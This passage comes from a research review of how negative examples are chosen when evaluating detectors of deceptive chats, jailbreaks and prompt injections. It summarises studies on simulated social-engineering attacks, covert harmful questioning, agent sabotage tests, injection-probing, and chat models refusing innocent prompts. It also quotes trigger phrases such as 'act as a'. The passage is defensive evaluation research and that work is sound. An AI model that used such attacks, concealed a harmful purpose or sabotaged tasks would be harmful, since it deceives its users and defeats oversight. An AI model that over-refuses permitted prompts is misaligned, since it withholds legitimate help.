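This makes the false positive rate hard to interpret. Their best detector had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.82 on fragments, which means it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the negative ones. But the detector is meant to monitor a chat continuously and raise an alarm as soon as the chat looks suspicious. If a long innocent chat contained 20 fragments, and each had an independent 2.6% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 41%. False alarms within a chat probably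 cluster, so the real figure could be lower, but measuring it would require complete innocent chats. Vogt and colleagues list the lack of such chats as a limitation and do not consider their models ready for real use.

The researchers in this exchange recognized the problem years ago, but none of them measured how much accuracy changes when messages between friends or relatives replace the chat-room logs.

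### Healthy volunteers in medicine

Medicine has estimates of how measured accuracy changes with the choice of controls. Suppose researchers try a new blood test on patients with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers. The test may separate the two groups easily and still fail in a clinic, where doctors need to distinguish early disease from other illnesses with similar symptoms. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, calls this spectrum bias and explains that researchers who sample sick and well people separately tend to choose people who are more clearly sick or well than the people tested in practice.

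Studies of this bias use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines recall and the false positive rate:

DOR = [recall / (1 − recall)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)].

A useless test has a DOR of 1, and better tests have higher values. To measure the effect of a study design, researchers divide the typical DOR of studies with that design by the DOR of studies without it. If the result is above 1, the design makes tests look better.

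Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Studies that compared patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios (DORs) 3.0 times as high as studies of patients from ordinary clinical practice. Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found a corresponding ratio of 4.9 for studies that combined severe cases with healthy controls, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

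If the false positive rate is 10% in a study with separate controls, a ratio of 3 means the rate among ordinary patients would be 25%, assuming recall stays the same.

The same calculation applies to the conversation detectors. Their positive examples and thresholds stayed fixed when the benign sets changed, so recall cancels out and only the odds of a false alarm remain.

| Comparison | Ratio of DORs | 95% interval |
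| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical tests: separate controls against clinical patients | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 |
| Medical tests: severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 |
| Scam detector: original 150 against 76 scam-like conversations | 2.6 | 0.7–9.9 |
| Jailbreak detector: synthetic chats against WildChat | 104 | 61–177 |

The scam detector's ratio is similar to the medical ratios, though it is also compatible with no effect. The jailbreak detector's ratio is far larger. Tuning its threshold to the synthetic chats explains little of the size, because the ratio would still be about 76 at a threshold that flags 10% of WildChat conversations.

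The medical figures reflect more than the choice of controls. Researchers who recruit healthy volunteers often recruit severely ill patients too, which raises recall. A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, found consistent evidence that separate sampling affects accuracy, but the biases it examined generally affected recall more than false positives. Some of the threefold difference may therefore come from easy positives. Combining both error rates into one number can also hide a bias, because opposite effects on the two can leave the ratio close to 1, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

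The effect of the controls also depends on the test. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reviews a blood protein used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pooled AUC was 0.90 in six trials that included healthy people among the controls, and 0.85 in four trials whose controls all had inflammation without infection. The review did not test whether the difference was significant.

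The measured accuracy of the tuberculosis tests in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* barely changed when the researchers excluded four studies with separate control groups. The remaining five gave a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 1%. Accuracy probably held steady because the tests detect the bacterium's genetic material, which is absent from healthy people and from patients with other diseases. The sepsis test is less specific because it measures a blood protein that rises with inflammation. Detectors of deceptive conversations are more like the sepsis test, because they rely on indirect signs, such as tone or a shared theme, that innocent conversations can also have.

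The analogy is weakest when it comes to choosing controls. A doctor usually orders a diagnostic test for somebody with symptoms, so healthy volunteers are the wrong comparison. A chatbot developer who scans every conversation is closer to screening the general population, where healthy controls are appropriate because most people are healthy. The medical warning applies more directly when the detector examines only conversations that somebody has already found suspicious.

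## How are matched negatives built, and what do they rule out?

A developer who wants a harder comparison than ordinary chats has to find or create innocent conversations that resemble the deceptive ones. Researchers have done this by keeping the simulator, the opening, the speaker or most of the wording the same, and each choice removes different confounds.

### Switching the intent in a simulator

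In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) generated 1,350 conversations between two simulated people on a service like LinkedIn. One claims to be a recruiter, a journalist or someone offering academic funding. The researchers varied the other's personality. In 900 conversations, the first character secretly wants personal details, financial information or intellectual property. In the other 450, the researchers kept the role but removed that goal.

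The same language model, Mixtral-8x22B, plays both characters in every conversation, with a limit of ten turns. Each role makes up a third of each class. A detector therefore can't succeed by recognising the author, the platform or that somebody is recruiting.

The remaining confounds come from the prompts. The malicious prompt describes a character who is "highly aggressive and stealthy" and "will not give up". The neutral role prompts that Kumarage and colleagues print contain nothing like this; one describes a journalist looking to connect. The malicious prompt also names a type of information to steal, while the neutral prompts don't specify anything to ask for. A detector trained on this data could learn to flag anyone who is pushy or asks for bank details, including a real recruiter setting up payroll.

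The attacker's persistence seems to show in the text. Kumarage and colleagues found that failed attacks were the easiest to detect, because the attacker often kept repeating open requests. Persistence may be a real sign of fraud, but here the researchers wrote it into only one class. A closer match would give the honest recruiter the same persistence and need for information, so that the two differed only in how they intended to use it.

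Kumarage and colleagues tested several detectors and reported accuracy and F1 scores. These scores are consistent with a test set of 300 malicious and 300 benign conversations, and the counts below are calculated on that basis.

| Detector | Malicious caught | Benign flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 99 (33%) | 87 (29%) |
| Llama 3 8B, one example of each class | 267 (89%) | 219 (73%) |
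| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 47 (16%) | 0 (0%) |
| SE-OmniGuard, the researchers' own system | about 246 (82%) | about 58 (19%) |

Llama 3 barely distinguished attacks from innocent conversations, and seeing one example of each made it flag far more of both. GPT-4o-mini flagged no innocent conversations but missed most attacks. SE-OmniGuard did much better, but the researchers gave it the target's personality and a list of attack strategies, which a real detector might not have. They did not run the same detectors on random chats, so we don't know how much of the difficulty comes from the matching.

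The labels record what the researchers told the model to do. Two people read the 900 malicious conversations to judge whether the attacks had succeeded, but Kumarage and colleagues describe no similar review of the 450 benign ones. A related project gives a reason to check the benign labels too. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) simulated 3,201 scam conversations for *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* and used simple rules to label how each victim had responded. An audit later changed 1,594 of the labels (49.8%). For example, the rules had counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. Labels taken from the prompt avoid this kind of mistake, but they are wrong whenever the model doesn't follow its instructions.

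Lochstampfor and Roy first tried Anthropic's Claude, which would not play a scammer convincingly, so they switched to Qwen 2.5. A developer in the same position might write the innocent conversations with one model and the scams with a more permissive one. The detector could then learn to tell the two models apart.

### Keeping the opening and rewriting the rest

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, needed innocent versions of conversations in which an AI tutor had a hidden agenda. In the original experiment, participants chatted with the tutor about a subject of their choice. The tutor had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link, run obscure code or find somebody's email address. Xu and colleagues kept 64 conversations in which the participant did one of these things.

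Each of the 36 controls begins with the first three turns of an original conversation, before any deception had occurred. GPT-4o-mini then wrote another 7 to 12 turns of user and assistant dialogue without the hidden agenda. The controls therefore start in the same tutoring setting as the deceptive conversations, cover similar subjects and are about as long.

However, the method introduces a new confound. After the third turn, a real person writes the user's messages in the deceptive conversations, while a language model writes them in the controls. The assistant's messages may also have a different author. A trained classifier could use these differences, and as earlier sections described, text from language models is easy to recognise. The deception also succeeds in every deceptive conversation, so these conversations all contain a user who agrees to do something.

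On 60 of these conversations, GPT-5-mini was right 81.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 83.3%. Labeling every conversation suspicious would score about 64%. Neither the model nor the raters had trained on the collection, so they probably weren't relying on who wrote the endings. Xu and colleagues did not test the same judges with other controls, so the effect of this matching is unknown as well.

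A developer could remove the authorship confound by having the same model continue each opening twice, once with the hidden agenda and once without. This would produce true pairs, but it would also replace the real people in the deceptive conversations with simulated ones.

Matched negatives can also fail as controls if they still contain the intent to deceive. For another collection in the same study, taken from a sabotage test for AI agents called SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript non-deceptive if the agent finished its official task but not its secret one. Such a transcript may contain a failed attempt at sabotage, which closely matches a successful one but is mislabelled if the detector is meant to recognise intent.

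### The same speaker lying and telling the truth

Simulators make matching easy, but a language model acts out the deception. The Columbia X-Cultural Deception corpus instead records 340 people who each told both lies and truths. *Linguistic Cues to Deception and Perceived Deception in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) describes the procedure. Each person answered 24 biographical questions on a form and invented false answers to a random half. A stranger then interviewed them, asked follow-up questions and judged each answer.

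Everyone lied on half the questions, so a speaker's identity, accent, age and personality don't help predict the label. The researchers also balanced the questions across the corpus, so a question about someone's mother is as likely to have a true answer as a false one.

A major advantage of random assignment over the other methods is that it balances even the confounds nobody considered, apart from chance differences, whereas matching removes only those the researcher thought of. But random assignment can't balance differences that arise afterwards. For example, invented answers may be more often about certain subjects, such as impressive jobs, and a classifier could learn to detect those subjects instead of deception.

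The best classifier used counts of words in psychological and grammatical categories. It was right 72.8% of the time when it had the answers to follow-up questions and 65.8% when it had only the first answer. The interviewers were right 56.8% of the time. The set was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

So close matching can leave real signal. This is more encouraging than the near-chance result on the stories collected by Barsever and colleagues, who also had each person write both truths and lies. Those stories were very short, and Levitan and colleagues' results suggest that more dialogue helps. The two studies also used different classifiers, so length may not fully explain the difference.

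We can learn less from the corpus about coordinated intent, because each lie concerns one fact and the label applies to an answer instead of a whole conversation. A deceptive answer can also contain true statements. In one example, a speaker lies about their mother being a doctor and then says truthfully that she worked late. A fraudster who spends weeks building trust may instead make many true statements that serve one hidden purpose.

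### Editing a conversation until its label changes

The closest match to a text is the same text with a few words changed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker 65 cents.

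A neural network trained on the original film reviews correctly classified 79.3% of other originals but only 55.7% of reviews edited to reverse the verdict. It had partly learned which kinds of film people like. In simpler classifiers trained on the same reviews, words such as "romantic" and "horror" helped predict the verdict. An editor who reverses the verdict on a horror film leaves the word "horror" in place, so across both versions it occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews. After training on both versions, the network scored 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on revisions.

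Editing also leaves traces. BERT, a larger language model, could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. This is less of a problem for the reviews because the workers edited in both directions, so a revised review was equally likely to be positive or negative. But if a developer only edits deceptive conversations into innocent ones, a detector can use the traces of editing to identify the innocent ones. The regenerated tutoring conversations have this weakness.

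Researchers disagree about whether such pairs make better training data. Kaushik and colleagues' network correctly classified 82.7% of Amazon reviews after training on pairs, and 65.9% after training on the same amount of data made up only of originals. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports no such advantage on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding pairs sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples.

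Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer the explanation that editors change only some of the features that matter, so a model may fail to learn the rest. For example, if every editor turns a scam into an innocent chat by deleting the request for money, the demand for secrecy stays in both versions and the detector learns to ignore it. Joshi and He also found that edited pairs can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

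The case for using edited pairs as a test is stronger. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of correctly labeled examples within a small distance of a starting example. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. Suppose each set has one deceptive and one innocent conversation on the same topic. A detector that responds only to the topic labels both conversations the same way, so it gets one right in every set. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. A detector that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy, but its consistency is 25%. Consistency therefore distinguishes two failures with the same accuracy.

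None of these editing experiments involved deception, and the method would suit some kinds of deceptive conversation better than others. An editor can make a scam honest by changing what the stranger asks for. In long conversations, it may be hard to tell what needs changing. When two workers revised the same review, their edits overlapped by 42% on the shortest reviews and 16% on the longest. For covert questions to a chatbot, a minimal edit may not exist, because each question is already harmless and the purpose isn't written anywhere.

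### When matching removes real evidence

Matching has a drawback that epidemiologists call over-matching. *Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of whether travel causes blood clots, which compared patients with their own partners. Partners are a convenient comparison because they share many habits, but they also tend to travel together.

Suppose 30% of patients travelled recently, compared with 15% of the population. The odds of recent travel are 2.4 times as high among patients. If 25% of the patients' partners travelled, because many went on the same trips, comparing patients with partners lowers the ratio to 1.3, and travel looks almost harmless. The investigators avoided this error with an analysis that accounted for the pairing.

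Matching deceptive and benign dialogues on a property stops a detector from using that property as evidence. The developer wants this if the property differs because of how the examples were collected, but matching removes a useful cue if it differs because deceivers behave differently.

Levitan and colleagues found that lies ran longer than truths in both seconds and words, even though the same people told both. Trimming the two classes to equal length would discard part of this real difference. In the WildChat comparison, Sheta and colleagues matched benign chats to attacks by number of turns, which would also have removed any real signal in the number of turns.

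In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* (2016), Li, Yuan and colleagues simulated nine causal arrangements of an exposure, a disease and a third factor. Matching on the third factor reduced bias when that factor caused both the exposure and the disease, although the analysis still had to adjust for it. Matching created bias when the factor was a consequence of the exposure or a step between exposure and disease. These results don't transfer directly to detectors, because Li and colleagues were estimating the effect of a cause, while a detector only needs to predict a label. Their advice to work out what causes what before choosing the variables to match on still applies.

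A developer could match negatives to deceptive conversations on features settled before the deception began, such as the platform, the language and the limit on turns. Features the deceiver chooses, such as tone and the order of the questions, are better left unmatched. Topic is hard to classify because it can belong to either group. All the deceptive sets in the geometric study concern explosives because the researchers picked that task, but a real bomb-maker also asks about explosives because of what they intend to do.

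Matched negatives can understate a detector's usefulness, because a comparison within one topic doesn't measure how well the detector tells topics apart. A chatbot operator may reasonably treat questions about detonators as more worrying than questions about bees. But telling topics apart doesn't show that the detector recognises deception, because a keyword filter could do it too.

*Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that in medical research, when a factor is related to both exposure and disease, matching on it without the right analysis makes the association between the two look too weak. Choosing controls at random and ignoring the factor makes the association look too strong, and this error is larger. If the factor is unrelated to either the exposure or the disease, random controls are better because matching only adds bias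 and wastes data. By analogy, a detector's results may look too good with random negatives and too poor with closely matched ones. Reporting both would show how much of its performance depends on the matched properties.

### A test for the geometric detector

Nobody has published matched negatives for Kumar and Cummings's detector, but their generator could produce them. Its prompt templates have a blank for the task. Five phrasings ask for useful questions about the task, and five tell the model to conceal its purpose. All ten would work equally well whether the task is building a bomb or repairing a bicycle.

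One possible design uses four harmless themes, such as beekeeping, baking, house painting and bicycle repair, and four sensitive ones, such as explosives, medicines, locks and computer networks. Each theme gets a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. For bicycle repair, these could be servicing one's own brakes and secretly damaging a rival's. For explosives, they could be studying for a quarry safety exam and building a bomb.

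For each theme, Mistral-7B would write 25 sets of five questions for each purpose, with the same templates, list of banned words and instruction to conceal the purpose. It would also write 25 sets per theme for the legitimate purpose without the concealment instruction. This makes 200 sets of each of the three kinds, or 600 in total. The researchers would replace any set, of any kind, that contained a banned word.

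Two details could invalidate the comparison. If only the harmful sets used evolved templates, the evolutionary search would leave a trace in one class. The simplest solution is to use the original templates for all sets. The target topic in the detector's features should be the theme, such as "bicycle brakes", for all sets on that theme. If the target topic were the task instead, it would differ between the purposes and could reveal the label.

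The researchers would first run the existing detector unchanged. The possible explanations predict different alarms.

| What the detector responds to | Legitimate, not concealed | Legitimate, concealed | Harmful, concealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any shared theme | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Sensitive subjects | Flagged on sensitive themes | Flagged on sensitive themes | Flagged on sensitive themes |
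| Concealment | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Harmful hidden purpose | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

The bottom row would support Kumar and Cummings's claim that coordinated deceptive intent leaves a stable geometric footprint. The concealment row would support the narrower claim that hiding a purpose changes how the questions are arranged, but only if the result holds for different wordings of the instruction. Either of the top two rows would refute the claim that this detector recognises deception.

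Real results will be less tidy, so the researchers should choose a measure in advance. A good one is the AUC for separating harmful from legitimate concealed sets within each theme, averaged over the eight themes. If the detector can't separate them, this average would usually fall between 0.44 and 0.56 by chance. An average above 0.7, with every theme above 0.5, would strongly support the claim. An average near 0.5 would count heavily against it, especially if the same detector still separated the themed sets from the old sampled chats.

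Even if the network fails at this stage, the footprint could still exist. Kumar and Cummings trained on one deceptive theme and mostly unrelated chats, so their network may have been able to tell them apart without learning the footprint. The next step would be to train the same small network on the concealed sets from seven themes and test it on the eighth, repeating this for every theme. Each round would have 350 training sets, compared with about 146 in the original study. If the AUC is still near 0.5, the seven features probably contain no usable trace of the purpose. If it rises well above that, the footprint exists and the network did not learn it from the original negative examples.

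The harmful purpose could itself leave an artificial trace, because a language model asked to help a saboteur may reproduce a stereotype of how saboteurs talk. Comparing the two kinds of legitimate sets shows the effect of the concealment instruction, but not this trace. A second generator would help, and human writers would help more. Following the Columbia design, 50 volunteers could each write one set for a legitimate purpose and one for a harmful purpose, on randomly assigned themes. A detector that had learned only Mistral-7B's stereotype should do badly on these sets.

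On the sensitive themes, the innocent label may reflect only the purpose stated in the prompt. The exam candidate and the bomb-maker might ask the same five questions. That would be a serious defect in training data, but here it would be a legitimate negative result, because the test is of the claim that intent shows in the questions. The researchers could check by asking human raters or a strong language model to pick the harmful set from each pair. If they succeed on bicycles but do no better than chance on explosives, the labels for explosives reflect the prompts more than the text, and the researchers should report the two groups of themes separately.

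## Do adversarially chosen negatives make detectors better?

Adversarial negatives target a detector's likely mistakes more directly than matched ones do. Most experiments with them concern prompt injections and jailbreaks, and nearly all use single texts instead of conversations. Training on adversarial negatives usually removed the false alarms it targeted, but removed fewer on innocent text from other sources, and sometimes almost none.

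### Writing innocent text around the features of attacks

One method is to write innocent text with a feature typical of attacks, as Adnan and colleagues did with benign chats that open like scams. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, did this for prompt injections. They had noticed that detectors treated words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, so a programmer who asked about ignoring a warning could set off a false alarm. They built their test set, NotInject, in three steps.

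1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then calculated Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w), the benign rank minus the malicious rank. A word that ranks 5,000th in ordinary requests and 40th in attacks has a difference of 4,960, which makes it a candidate.
2. GPT-4o-mini filtered out candidates with no particular link to attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 trigger words.
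3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The model and then the researchers checked that the sentences were safe.

Li and Liu tested existing detectors on these sentences and on attacks from other collections.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
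| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains only innocent text, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 almost never flags anything. A false positive rate on adversarial negatives therefore means little without the detector's recall on attacks.

Counting words works for attacks that have telltale words, but it would not work for the covert questions of Kumar and Cummings, who told their generator to avoid such words. An equivalent set of negatives for their detector would need a different feature, such as five questions that stay close to one subject. The beekeeper who asks ten questions about mites is one such negative.

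### Mining a detector's mistakes

Hard-negative mining doesn't require anyone to guess which features cause trouble. For conversations, the loop would be:

1. Train a first detector on the deceptive conversations and a random sample of ordinary ones.
2. Score a large pool of other ordinary conversations with it.
3. Select the conversations with the highest scores.
4. Read them and remove any that are actually deceptive.
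5. Add the rest to the negative examples and retrain the detector.
6. Repeat until a round finds few new mistakes, then test on conversations that played no part in the loop.

*Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019) uses a similar loop to match a name in a text to the right entry in a database. Each round adds fewer new examples than the last. The task suits mining because a name in context usually has very few possible matches, so an entry that the model ranks above the correct one is almost certainly wrong. In other tasks, according to the paper, mined negatives could be unlabeled positives.

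That is the main danger for deception detectors, because the "benign" conversations with the highest scores are the most likely to be unlabeled attacks. In the earlier contamination example, as the detector made fewer real mistakes, hidden attacks made up a larger share of its alarms. Mining therefore becomes more dangerous as a detector improves. A developer who skipped step 4 would train the detector to ignore the attacks it had just found.

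Other fields have developed ways to reduce this risk:

- A slower and more accurate model can score the mined items again and discard likely positives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey of search systems, gives an example where dealing with such errors raised a score from 81.9 to 84.1.
- *Clue-Guided Money Laundering Group Discovery* (2026) takes hard negatives only from a middle range of scores. It also waits until the model has had some initial training and limits how many it adds. This avoids the most suspicious items, but it also discards the innocent ones that the detector gets most badly wrong.
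- A second source of evidence can separate mistakes from real finds. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) checks whether a detected face also appears in the neighboring video frames. If it appears in only one frame, it is probably a false alarm and becomes a hard negative. For chats, the second source might be whether the same account later broke the rules.

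Hidden attacks are also useful as training data once found. *Lesion Harvester* (2020), a method for medical scans, sorts a detector's findings into unlabeled lesions and hard negatives, and uses both in the next round of training. A developer could do the same by reading the highest-scoring chats and so collect real deceptive conversations, which are much harder to obtain than constructed ones.

Li and Liu found a way to collect a detector's mistakes without this risk. They fed their trained detector every token in its vocabulary, typically a word or part of a word, one at a time. A single token can't carry out an attack, so every alarm was a mistake. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of the flagged tokens. After Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added, the share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the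 share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. When they fine-tuned the existing detector instead, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject sentences.

The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the general benefit. The same model generated the new training texts and the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt and the same pattern of one, two or three chosen words. On innocent text from other collections, the false positive rate fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%.

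Even one round of mining would help show what Kumar and Cummings's detector has learned. If its 8.9% false positive rate held on real chats, it would flag about 890 of 10,000 WildChat conversations. Reading 100 of those would show whether most of them stay on one subject, as we would expect if the detector had learned to recognize themes.

### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is the clearest test of whether the benefit carries over. It covers prompt injections in single English prompts, so it has no examples of a purpose spread over several turns. Shire and Kim trained detectors on about 27,000 prompts, roughly half of them attacks, and tested them on two kinds of innocent prompt that discuss security, system instructions and similar subjects.

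The first kind is 872 prompts from three public collections (LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly). Shire and Kim selected them by subject, not by whether a detector had flagged them. The second kind is 600 prompts they wrote to resemble attacks, split equally among eight categories, including security education, role-play and guardrail design.

The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set. It flagged only 1.2% of the innocent prompts in that set, but 31% of the innocent security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the authored ones.

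Shire and Kim then added 419 authored hard negatives to the training data and retrained. They did the same with a smaller model, DistilBERT. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | Authored prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DeBERTa | F1 on the ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 |
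| DistilBERT | Authored prompts flagged | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public prompts flagged | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| DistilBERT | F1 on the ordinary test | 0.983 | 0.983 |

On public prompts, the DeBERTa detector's performance hardly changed, and DistilBERT's improvement was not statistically significant across the five runs. A developer who tested only on authored prompts would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

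The number of hard negatives made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419, and the results differed by no more than the usual variation between runs. But 419 examples are only about 1.5% of the training data, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from tens of thousands.

A higher threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one run, the original DeBERTa detector wrongly gave 32% of the hard prompts a score of at least 0.9. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on public prompts still averaged 22.6%.

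Hidden attacks can't explain much of the 31%. The first author rechecked 200 of the hard prompts and judged 197 clearly benign. A second annotator, who couldn't see the original labels, disagreed about only one prompt.

Shire and Kim call this pattern "provenance-sensitive over-defense", meaning that whether the remedy works depends on where the innocent text came from. To find out why, they separated the prompts' structure from their source by marking public prompts that contain an explicit instruction of a kind common in attacks, such as "act as a", "imagine you are" or "run the following script". The DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. The difference also appeared within a single source, so differences between the collections can't fully explain it.

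A prompt's source was still correlated with false alarms after controlling for structure. The partial correlation was 0.17 for source and 0.25 for structure. The detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. LMSYS-Chat-1M is the only one of the three that contributed no benign training examples. This fits Fomin's results, in which the detector did much worse on some benign sources that it had not trained on.

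I would treat the estimate for source cautiously. Shire and Kim deliberately marked only the most explicit instructions, so some of the apparent effect of source may come from subtler structure that they didn't mark. They also compared existing collections and didn't retrain without each source in turn, which they describe as the direct test.

They also did not test hard negatives drawn from the same kind of public text as the prompts that caused the false alarms. Mining a random sample of chats would provide such negatives. Their result therefore counts against relying on authored negatives, but does not show whether mined ones would work better.

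### Do the benefits carry over in other experiments?

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on two collections of attacks aimed at AI assistants that read email and other documents. The classifier flagged 65.2% of the sentences in NotInject, a set of hard negatives. After they added part of NotInject to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest.

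GPT-4o-mini wrote all 339 sentences used for training and testing, building them around the same 113 words. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the classifier learned to recognize this kind of sentence as innocent, but not that it would accept a real security manual or a colleague's email about instructions.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) provide a rough test of that in *CAPTURE*. They trained detectors on new harmless requests about films, shares and Python code that contained NotInject's trigger words. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of similar harmless prompts, but 21.0% of the NotInject sentences. Li and Liu's basic detector, which was trained without hard negatives and on somewhat different data, flagged 24.8% of the NotInject sentences. Even with the same trigger words, most of the benefit seems to have been limited to prompts in the same format as the training examples.

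Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report more encouraging results in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They used multi-step runs of AI agents, which resemble conversations more than single prompts do. In each attacked run, the agent reads a document or message with a hidden instruction. A probe on the agent's activations has to detect the attack just before the agent acts.

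The usual negative examples for these probes are other moments in the attacked runs, so a probe can do well by detecting the position in the run. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative. The matched negative, called a clean twin, is the same moment of the same task without the injection. The adversarial negative, called a look-alike, has a harmless notice in the same formatted block that the attacks use. They also tested the probes on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which were not in any probe's training data.

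| Added to the training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

These figures are medians over six models, for new tasks in applications the probes had trained on. Each kind of negative mainly fixed the shortcut it was designed for, so matched and adversarial negatives were not interchangeable. The last column shows a real benefit on a kind of text absent from the training data, although the researchers wrote that text too.

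The benefit weakened when the format changed. With all the additions, the probe flagged 11% of look-alikes in the format it had trained on, but 49% in two other attack formats. Without the additions, it flagged 92% of the look-alikes in those two formats, so about half of the false alarms remained.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes *WildJailbreak*, an older four-part dataset that includes adversarial negatives.

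| | Plain style | Attack-like style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Innocent request | 50,050 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote plain innocent prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about eliminating bacteria when preparing raw sushi. Language models then rewrote both harmful and innocent prompts using tricks from real users' jailbreak attempts. In the resulting dataset, 62.3% of the harmful prompts and 61.1% of the innocent ones have an attack-like style. An attack-like style therefore adds only log(0.623/0.611), or about 0.02, to the ideal score from the start of the report. Without the innocent prompts in the bottom-right cell, an attack-like style would be enough to show that a prompt in the dataset is harmful.

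*WildTeaming at Scale* trained a chat model, not a detector, and measured how often it refused. After training on only the harmful parts of the safety data, the model refused 54.4% of innocent prompts written in an attack-like style. After training on all four parts, it refused 1.6%, but the share of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 1.7%. The test prompts again came from the same process as the training prompts. On a separate collection of plain innocent prompts, refusals fell only from 10.0% to 8.8%, but the same model trained without any of this safety data refused 8.4%, so there was little room for improvement.

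### What adversarial negatives cost

Adversarial negatives share features with attacks, so training on them makes a detector give those features less weight. The detector may then miss attacks that have few other signs. Kale and Vishwanath saw this when they tested their probe in applications it had not been trained on. With the same classifier and the usual threshold, the probe caught 89% of attacks written as plain text before they added the new training data and 58% after.

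Part of such a loss may come from the threshold. In new applications, the probe gave lower scores to everything, but it ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.78. The email classifier of Hashmi and colleagues ranked attacks in one collection about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.904 instead of 0.899, although its F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.730. A developer who adds hard negatives should therefore choose the threshold again before concluding that the detector has become worse.

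Controlling false alarms with the threshold alone can reduce recall far more. When Hashmi and colleagues raised the threshold of a detector without hard-negative training until it flagged about 5% of NotInject, it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the same collection. But even with hard-negative training, a strict threshold can miss most attacks of some kinds. The strict version of their full system flagged 2.1% of NotInject and caught only 2.3% of the attacks in a collection from NVIDIA. A more lenient version caught all of those attacks but flagged 27.7% of NotInject.

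Overfitting to the style of the hard set is harder to notice, because scores on the usual test improve. PIDS-Bench revealed it only because Shire and Kim reported results for authored and public prompts separately. DeBERTa's combined false positive rate fell from 38.3% to 18.4% because false positives were nearly eliminated on 600 prompts, while the rate on the other 872 did not change. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one hard set from a different source and author out of training.

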